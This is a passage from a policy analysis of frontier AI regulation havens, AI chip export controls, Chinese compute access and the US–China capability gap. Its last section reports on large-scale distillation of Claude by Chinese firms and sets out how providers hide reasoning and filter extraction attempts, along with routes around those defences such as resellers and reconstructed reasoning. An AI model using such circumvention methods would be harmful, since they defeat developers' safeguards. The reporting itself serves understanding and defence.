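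Governments have also learned to regulate ships when they arrive. European inspectors can board a foreign ship in port and detain it if it is unsafe. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the United States passed a law in 1990 that gradually kept tankers without double hulls out of its ports, whatever flag they flew. Oil companies that wanted to sell to Americans had to use safer ships. The AI Act similarly applies to developers that sell in the European market, wherever they are based. But while an inspector can see whether a tanker has a double hull, a regulator can't tell from a chatbot's answers how its developer trained it.

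### Small and open-weight models

A haven is much easier to imagine for small models and for open-weight models that someone else has trained. A company with few staff could download a strong open model, remove its safeguards on a few rented servers and sell access from almost anywhere. It might not want customers who care about the law. Nussbaum worries mainly about companies like this. He notes that large firms with a lot to lose owned the most effective systems in 2023, and he expects models to become smaller and spread to people with less to lose.

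The EU's rules are weaker here too. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could still act against a product sold in Europe, but it would have trouble finding a seller with no European office. People who run open weights themselves don't need a seller.

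Such a company could do a lot of harm without leading the field. It would depend on models that other developers had built and released, so tighter rules in San Francisco wouldn't give it a stronger model. If those rules stopped developers from publishing their best weights, the company might even end up with a weaker model.

The distinction would be less clear if frontier models became cheap to build. In January 2025 Caputo warned that frontier AI laws assume progress comes from ever larger training runs, which only a few companies can afford and regulators can easily track. He thought newer methods, such as having a model reason longer before answering, might spread frontier development among many more companies. So far these methods have also needed enormous amounts of compute, and the leading developers' spending has risen steeply since then. As long as that continues, a country that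 wants to host a frontier developer has to offer it hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

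## Whether a lightly regulated country can get the chips

Hardly any country could make the chips a frontier developer needs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip combines a processor with very fast memory, and making one takes companies in several countries.

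| Step | What happens | Leading companies | China's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits and write the software that runs on them | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Huawei |
| Lithography | A machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer | ASML (Netherlands) | Older ASML machines |
| Fabrication | A factory builds up the circuits on the wafer and cuts it into processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
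| High-bandwidth memory | A factory stacks memory chips so that data reach the processor quickly | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT |
| Packaging and servers | Factories join processor and memory, then build them into servers of eight chips or racks of 72 | TSMC for packaging, mostly Taiwanese companies for servers | Huawei, which links 384 weaker chips into one system |

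Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and China can't buy them. China's SMIC instead uses older machines that expose the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about a twofold lead in transistor density until at least 2030.

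Memory is currently an even tighter limit for China. A fast processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly, so designers put stacks of memory beside it and connect the two with thousands of tiny wires. China makes very little of this memory.

The United States doesn't manufacture most of these parts, but it claims authority over them. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to chips made abroad with certain American technology or equipment, which every advanced chip factory uses. A Taiwanese company that ships Nvidia servers to Malaysia may therefore need permission from the US government. A country with cheap power, empty land and no safety law would still depend on the United States and a few of its allies for the chips.

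### American controls from 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for its Chinese customers, and a year later BIS changed the limits to cover those too. The 2023 rules also barred sellers from sending chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with its head office in China.

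Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that in December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and more foreign-made goods. Six weeks later, BIS told chip factories to check more carefully who had designed the chips they were making. They had reason to, because a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

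President Biden's last big rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have extended licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into tiers, with few limits on close allies and caps on most others. It would also have controlled exports of some models' weights. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

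Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed more than once. In 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip made for that market, then reversed the ban. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, helped win the reversal, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). In December 2025 the administration said it would also allow sales of the H200. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever approved for China.

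Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent chips that they couldn't buy. The 2023 rules didn't mention renting, and BIS had long advised that selling computing power as a service was outside its control. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

### The rule of November 2026

A BIS rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it applies immediately, while the public can still comment on it until January 19, 2027.

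Its main part restricts what buyers do with chips. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center in any foreign country if the seller knows that the data center gives more than a certain amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

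The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A data center that rents 758 H100s to Chinese companies is therefore over the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this many chips would take 95 ordinary servers. If the data center uses Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips are enough to exceed the limit.

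The limit of 758 H100s is tiny by frontier standards. xAI's Memphis cluster of 2024 had 132 times as many chips, and OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was more than 2,200 times the limit. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculations, 758 H100s would need over ten years to do the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws begin to apply, while the Memphis cluster would need about a month. But the limit is low enough to apply to the Chinese engineers who took their training data to Malaysia in suitcases, since their 300 servers would hold 2,400 chips if each had the usual eight.

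The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, more than twice this limit. The lower limit makes it harder to assemble a cluster from many small rentals. BIS also counts data centers together if they share work over a network, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by renting 700 chips at each of ten linked sites.

To enforce the limit, BIS expects chip sellers to find out who their customers serve. A data center abroad must check whether Chinese owners control any of its clients and be ready to show the seller what it found. If it refuses, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller can clear up the doubt. The rule also covers chips already abroad. Data centers that were providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence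 to continue.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diverting chips to China, regardless of who rents the chips. Recipients with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments every month. Microsoft can therefore keep filling its data centers in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to American-run data centers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

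An American developer that relocated could lose the benefit of the exemption. If Anthropic moved its head office to Singapore and had no American parent, its new data centers there would need licences. Moving to Britain, Canada or Japan wouldn't cause this problem, because exports to close allies generally don't need a licence unless Chinese companies are involved. None of those countries has a binding frontier safety law that covers catastrophic risk, so export rules don't currently rule out every lightly regulated country. Washington could change that quickly, since the rule lets the Commerce Secretary extend the licence requirement to more countries in consultation with other officials.

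The rule has several gaps:

- It covers only data centers outside the United States, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips on American soil.
- It exempts data centers that serve Chinese companies only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products to show people. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify.
- BIS decides licence applications for data centers case by case, so Trump's officials could approve large rentals if they wanted to.

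It may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, but Congress never passed the bill. BIS now argues that the 2023 rules already covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. It tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, although many had relied on its earlier advice.

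*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026) is unusually open about the fact that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen such a thing. BIS still has to enforce the rule, and it might do so less eagerly than it would enforce a rule it had wanted.

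### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates has done more than any other small country to host frontier AI. In July 2026 the United States moved it into a group of countries generally reserved for close allies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, advanced chips still need a licence unless the buyer is a UAE government agency, an Emirati company that BIS has approved, or one of eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

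The UAE's leading AI company, G42, and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, have approval for only 270 days, until April 2027. After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* notes that BIS hasn't said how it will judge such applications, so private Emirati companies may gain little for now.

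American companies will use most of the chips sent to the UAE. G42 is building a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Its power capacity is more than half that of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with only a fifth going to G42.

Saudi Arabia is following a similar path on a smaller scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and gave G42 the same allowance. By the TPP measure, 35,000 of these chips equal about 119,000 H100s, or 7% of what OpenAI was using a month later. Humain also plans a large data center for xAI. The November 2026 rule keeps a licence requirement for Saudi Arabia, but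 BIS presumes approval for the country's group, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Both Gulf countries regulate frontier safety lightly, but the United States closely supervises their chips. If OpenAI disliked a new American safety law, it could put more of its compute in Abu Dhabi. But it holds its approval there as an American company, and it might lose that approval if it stopped being one. Washington could also attach safety conditions to later shipments, though so far its conditions have been about keeping the chips away from China.

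### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore came to host large numbers of chips with far less American supervision, mainly by renting them to foreign companies. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia, chiefly in these two countries.

Some chips went on from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but rarely by a factor of six. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

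Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports after the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to the country. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. A country that buys all its chips from American companies can hardly refuse when the US government demands such controls.

Singapore's best-known case is Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials suspect it of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies and organisations to its Entity List on November 23, 2026, so they now need a licence to get American technology.

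Hosting hasn't made any of these four countries a frontier developer. The UAE has come closest. An Abu Dhabi university and G42 released a reasoning model, K2 Think, in 2025, but it builds on an open model from Alibaba. Singapore's national language-model project has also used Alibaba's models as a base.

The companies that rent a data center decide what to train in it, and they usually keep the results. The host country earns rent and tax and gains some engineering jobs, but not necessarily the researchers or the experience of running large experiments. This could change, because the largest Gulf data centers are very new and the UAE government can now import chips for its own agencies without a licence. For now, a country that attracts chips mostly adds to the compute of developers based elsewhere.

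### Where China gets its compute

China gets computing power in four ways.

| Source | Size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Memory |
| Legal purchases from Nvidia | Few H200s so far, but more than a million gaming and design cards in 2026 (80,000 Hours) | Beijing's instruction to hold off on the H200 |
| Smuggling | About 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Enforcement in the countries chips pass through |
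| Renting abroad | The largest channel for American chips (80,000 Hours) | The November 2026 rule |

The smuggling estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of all the compute in China, which implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone was using. That total excludes chips rented abroad, and nobody has published a reliable count of those.

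The other two-thirds were chips that Chinese companies had bought legally or designed themselves. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading legal source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This was partly because American restrictions had interrupted Nvidia's official sales. When rented and smuggled chips are included, China still depends mainly on American designs. 80,000 Hours expects those designs to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027.

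Gaming cards show how hard it is to decide which chips to restrict. They are just weak enough to escape the export limits, and Chinese companies buy them for AI work in place of restricted chips. They are poor substitutes in a large training run because they lack the fast memory and connections of data center chips, but they can run finished models for customers.

### Why estimates of the American advantage differ

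Estimates of the American lead in compute range from about 7:1 to 50:1, mostly because people count different things.

| Ratio (US to China) | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 7 to 1 | Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022, including Chinese-made ones (Epoch AI) |
| About 14 to 1 | Chips that the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned at the end of 2025, against those of all Chinese companies (Epoch AI) |
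| About 16 to 1 | Total AI computing power in late 2026 (80,000 Hours) |
| About 26 to 1 | Nvidia's output in 2026 against Huawei's (Epoch AI) |
| About 50 to 1 | All the AI computing power the two countries make (80,000 Hours) |

The ratio based on ownership is higher than the one based on location because American companies own many chips in Europe and Asia. The ownership ratio also leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which makes China look weaker than it is. The 16 to 1 figure is close to the ownership ratio and probably uses a similar count. People also quote a ratio of about 11 to 1, which is between the location and ownership ratios, but it means little unless they say whether it includes smuggled and rented chips.

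The ratios for production are the highest because they exclude China's imports. They also count chips designed by American companies as American production, although factories in Taiwan make most of them. Nvidia isn't the only large American supplier. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

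The lower ratios are more useful for judging whether a Chinese developer could overtake an American one in the next year or two, because a rented or smuggled chip trains a model as well as any other. The production ratios show what would happen if China lost access to foreign chips. Even the 7 to 1 ratio compares whole countries, though, and in neither country do all the chips go to one developer. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

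### Rhodium's two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, has estimated how American policy could change the ratio between the chips installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In one scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. In the other, the United States strictly enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the unregulated channels. Each has two possible endings, depending on how quickly China's chip production grows.

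| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal on renting | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement of the controls doubles the United States' advantage over China in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030, China's own factories matter at least as much as enforcement. The United States would have a 5:1 advantage that year if it made a deal and Chinese production grew slowly, or if it enforced the controls and Chinese production grew quickly.

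The value of the controls depends heavily on whether they would speed up Chinese production, which these estimates can't show. If strict enforcement moved China from slow growth to fast growth, the United States would be no better off by 2030 than under a deal, although it would have had a bigger lead for several years. If Chinese production grew slowly whatever Washington did, enforcement would more than triple the US advantage.

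### Whether export controls backfire

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang is the best-known critic of the controls. He argues that they push China to build its own chips, shut American companies out of a large market, and give up the influence the United States would gain if Chinese developers depended on its technology. David Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he worked at the White House, despite warning that every month of the lead counts.

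Chinese commentators agree about self-reliance. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes experts who expect further restrictions to encourage more Chinese innovation.

Huawei's sales appear to support this argument. The company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 86% of a $67 billion domestic market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

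Huawei has a large share of the Chinese market, but it produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also several times as powerful, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, Huawei's newest model, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

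Huawei is far from self-reliant in memory. Half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Most of the rest use foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000, or 16% of its 2026 chips, have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's entire supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

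More demand can't help Huawei much while its suppliers are the bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's orders. Huawei could probably sell everything it makes even if Nvidia sold more chips in China, and it couldn't fill the gap if Nvidia sold fewer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says Beijing can create demand for Huawei by keeping American chips out of important industries. Beijing has already told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200, so it seems to want self-reliance even when Washington is willing to allow sales.

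Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment also have different effects. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers that it can't serve if lithography machines and memory are banned too. Huang's argument is mainly about the chip controls. The United States could in principle sell China more chips and still refuse to sell the machines.

The argument about self-reliance is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028, as CXMT expands. After that, the weakness of Huawei's processors becomes the main limit. Huawei hopes to overcome this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made this way isn't due until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to do something similar with much denser circuits.

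Analysts disagree about how quickly China can catch up in memory. Epoch AI puts Chinese memory two generations behind, whereas Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts it one generation behind, with the next generation due in 2027. If Futurum is right, Huawei could make more chips sooner, though their processors would still be weaker.

The controls may help China most by pushing its developers to improve the software for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes that software as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for that reason. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to find and fix those problems, which helps every later customer. Huawei, like Nvidia, was ready to run DeepSeek's V4 model on the day DeepSeek announced it. Huang's wish to keep Chinese developers on American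 software is therefore reasonable, even though it also suits his former company.

His claim about lost revenue is weaker at present, because chips are scarce. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next, so other customers would probably buy most of the chips that Nvidia didn't sell to China. The loss would matter much more if supply ever exceeded demand. Nvidia also hasn't lost all its Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in China brought it $7.9 billion in the three months to July 2026, though some of them may use the chips outside China. That was about 8% of Nvidia's revenue and two-thirds of what Huawei expects from AI chips in the whole year.

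A seller has influence over a customer only if the customer can't easily replace the seller and believes the seller might cut it off. Chinese developers still can't easily replace American chips. But if Washington keeps allowing sales to preserve its influence, it never uses that influence, and Beijing can build up its own industry in the meantime. Rhodium describes the policy of selling more as a bet that dependence will turn into strategic leverage. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 suggests that it understands this bet and wants to avoid becoming dependent.

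It is too early to measure the November rule's effect. Before BIS published it, Chinese AI companies were rushing to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to Reuters reporting in HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid spy scandal*. On November 13, the day after Huang resigned, shares in the developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell by 12% and 8.4%. Investors evidently thought losing access to American chips would hurt these companies, and that Huawei couldn't quickly supply replacements. Data centers can keep serving their existing Chinese customers until the February deadline. The number of licences BIS grants by then will show how much rented compute Washington intends to cut off.

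## How far China is behind and how much delay the United States can afford

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, but their best models are only months behind. Estimates published in 2026 put the gap at about one to nine months. Whether a two-month safety review could use up the American lead depends on which estimate is right.

### The main measurements

The longest-running comparison is Epoch AI's, which measures how long Chinese models took to match American models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

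In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese, with closed ones. Since January the open models had trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by about 8 points. The gap in months and the gap in points can disagree because progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the gap in months does not change that day.

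Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's best was rated 1,464, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The percentage means very little because the ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though no model had changed.

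A lead of 39 points on Arena's scale means that people prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, by about the same margin. Those two models are four to six points apart on the ECI, or roughly four or five months of progress, so the Stanford figure is compatible with a gap of several months. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates the gap at 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, which The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* calls a record low. That percentage also doesn't show how long China would take to close the gap.

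The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together, but only on hacking. They gave it 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs scripts in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to write working attacks. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 never wrote an attack that could run any code on the target machine, the most serious result. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

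The two institutes called these results preliminary and didn't convert them into a lag in months. An earlier British test found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models during most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

The highest recent estimate comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported in November 2026 that open models could fall nine months behind if American efforts to stop distillation succeed. The article gives no source for that figure. It reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put open models three to six months behind in September. It also cites a firmer figure from Epoch AI, which put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

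### Why the measurements disagree

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) applied several measures to Kimi K3 soon after its launch in July.

| Measure | Gap for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, time since American models had a similar score | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, distance between the two countries' trends | 2.9 months |
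| ECI, time since American models had a similar score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, distance between the two countries' trends | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forecast time for Moonshot or Z.ai to match Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 8.8 months |

The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models do best on these. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the day after K3's launch that the model came first in Arena's votes on web page design. But K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The ECI shows a larger gap because it gives more weight to hard tests.

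Easy tests hide differences between strong models. On SWE-bench, a popular coding test, the best scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year.

The last row of the table forecasts how long China will take to match today's best American model, whereas the usual estimate is how long ago American models were as good as China's are now. The forecast is the larger number if American models are improving faster than Chinese ones. In June, Jie Tang, co-founder of Z.ai, one of China's leading developers, made a similar forecast. He predicted a Chinese model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to Irene Zhang in *China's Mythos Moment*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so even if he is right, China will have taken up to nine months to match it.

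Unreleased models also make the gap harder to measure. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the announcement. ChinaTalk thinks American developers hold back their best models for longer than Chinese developers do, so it adds two months to its estimate of the American lead. In July, scaling01 suggested that K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't yet released their next models. The 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2026 fits that explanation, although the index had also changed its tests.

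Comparing open models with closed ones only roughly measures the gap between China and the United States. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4, are closed, and leaving out a strong one makes China look further behind than it is.

Some analysts think the real gap is smaller than the tests suggest. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites Chinese engineers and the growing market share of Chinese open models as evidence. But market share depends on price as well as ability, and those models are cheap. Seven months is a reasonable working figure for the gap in late 2026, with four and nine months as plausible extremes.

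### What sets the gap

Most analysts think compute determines how far China is behind. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American developers have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Given that difference, it is unclear why China isn't much further behind.

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with little compute could keep up: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs (distillation). Only the first could put it ahead, and Epoch sees little reason to expect that, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and American companies can pay for the best researchers. Copying methods helps both sides, since American developers also read Chinese papers, while distillation helps the follower most.

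The Institute for Progress has tried to measure how much. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours describe its estimate, which has four steps:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Given how models have improved with compute in the past, this should put the United States about 13 months ahead.
3. Experiments with distillation suggest that it saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months, as much as having four times as many chips would.
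4. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, which is close to what the ECI shows.

Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so under this estimate each doubling corresponds to three and a quarter months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, which corresponds to six and a half months.

The first weakness of this estimate is that it depends heavily on the ratio of 16 to 1. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% of the world's AI compute and countries other than the United States and China 10%, which leaves the United States with five times as much as China. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 5 to 1 implies a lead of seven and a half months. Compute alone would then explain the whole gap, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain. The ratio of 50 to 1 for the chips that the two countries make would imply a lead of 18 months. The ratio of 16 to 1 is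 probably better than either because it compares what developers can use.

Converting compute into months is also uncertain, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability and nobody knows how much less. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, argues that the compute needed may fall sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a given model in eight months, not 13. A commenter replied that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were unusually easy to match with less compute because their developers had used enormous amounts to make up for inefficient methods.

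The evidence on distillation comes mostly from small models. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an *Economist* article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The gains vary a lot by subject. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the compute needed for one mathematics test by a factor of a hundred or more, but only by several times for a test of graduate-level science. Small copies also score lower than the original. On the science test, DeepSeek's original R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. In DeepSeek's experiments, the company could see all of its own model's reasoning, whereas Chinese companies usually can't see all of Claude's.

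ChinaTalk thinks the estimate is too low because being behind helps Chinese developers in other ways. American companies pay a premium for new training data and practice tasks, and the sellers offer it to others much more cheaply a few months later. Secrets also spread when employees change jobs or spies steal them. ChinaTalk compares all this to "drafting", when a cyclist rides close behind another to avoid the wind. It estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

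Others think people exaggerate how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only so much and that Chinese developers have published real innovations. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. However, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the Institute for Progress's result. A plausible middle estimate is therefore that distillation halves the gap, though the effect could be much larger or smaller.

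### The scale of distillation and the defences against it

Distillation is an ordinary technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that some sell tools for it. The dispute is over companies using it on a competitor's model without permission. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American companies call a widely accepted practice theft when Chinese companies use it.

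The reported scale of distillation grew quickly during 2026. Early in the year Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Toner's Senate testimony (2026). MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these. In September Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. A developer can copy a model with far less data. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude, while others have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion.

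Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use filters to detect people who try to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the amount of data taken by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1% of attempts, down from 54%. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer. These measures may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue.

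But Anthropic expects distillers to get around them. Chinese customers can buy access to Claude from resellers abroad, some of whom also sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a customer has to see which files Claude edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese developer can copy those actions and check the code by running it.

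Hacking ability may be easier to protect from copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weak hacking results. American developers block many hacking requests, so Chinese developers presumably have less to copy.

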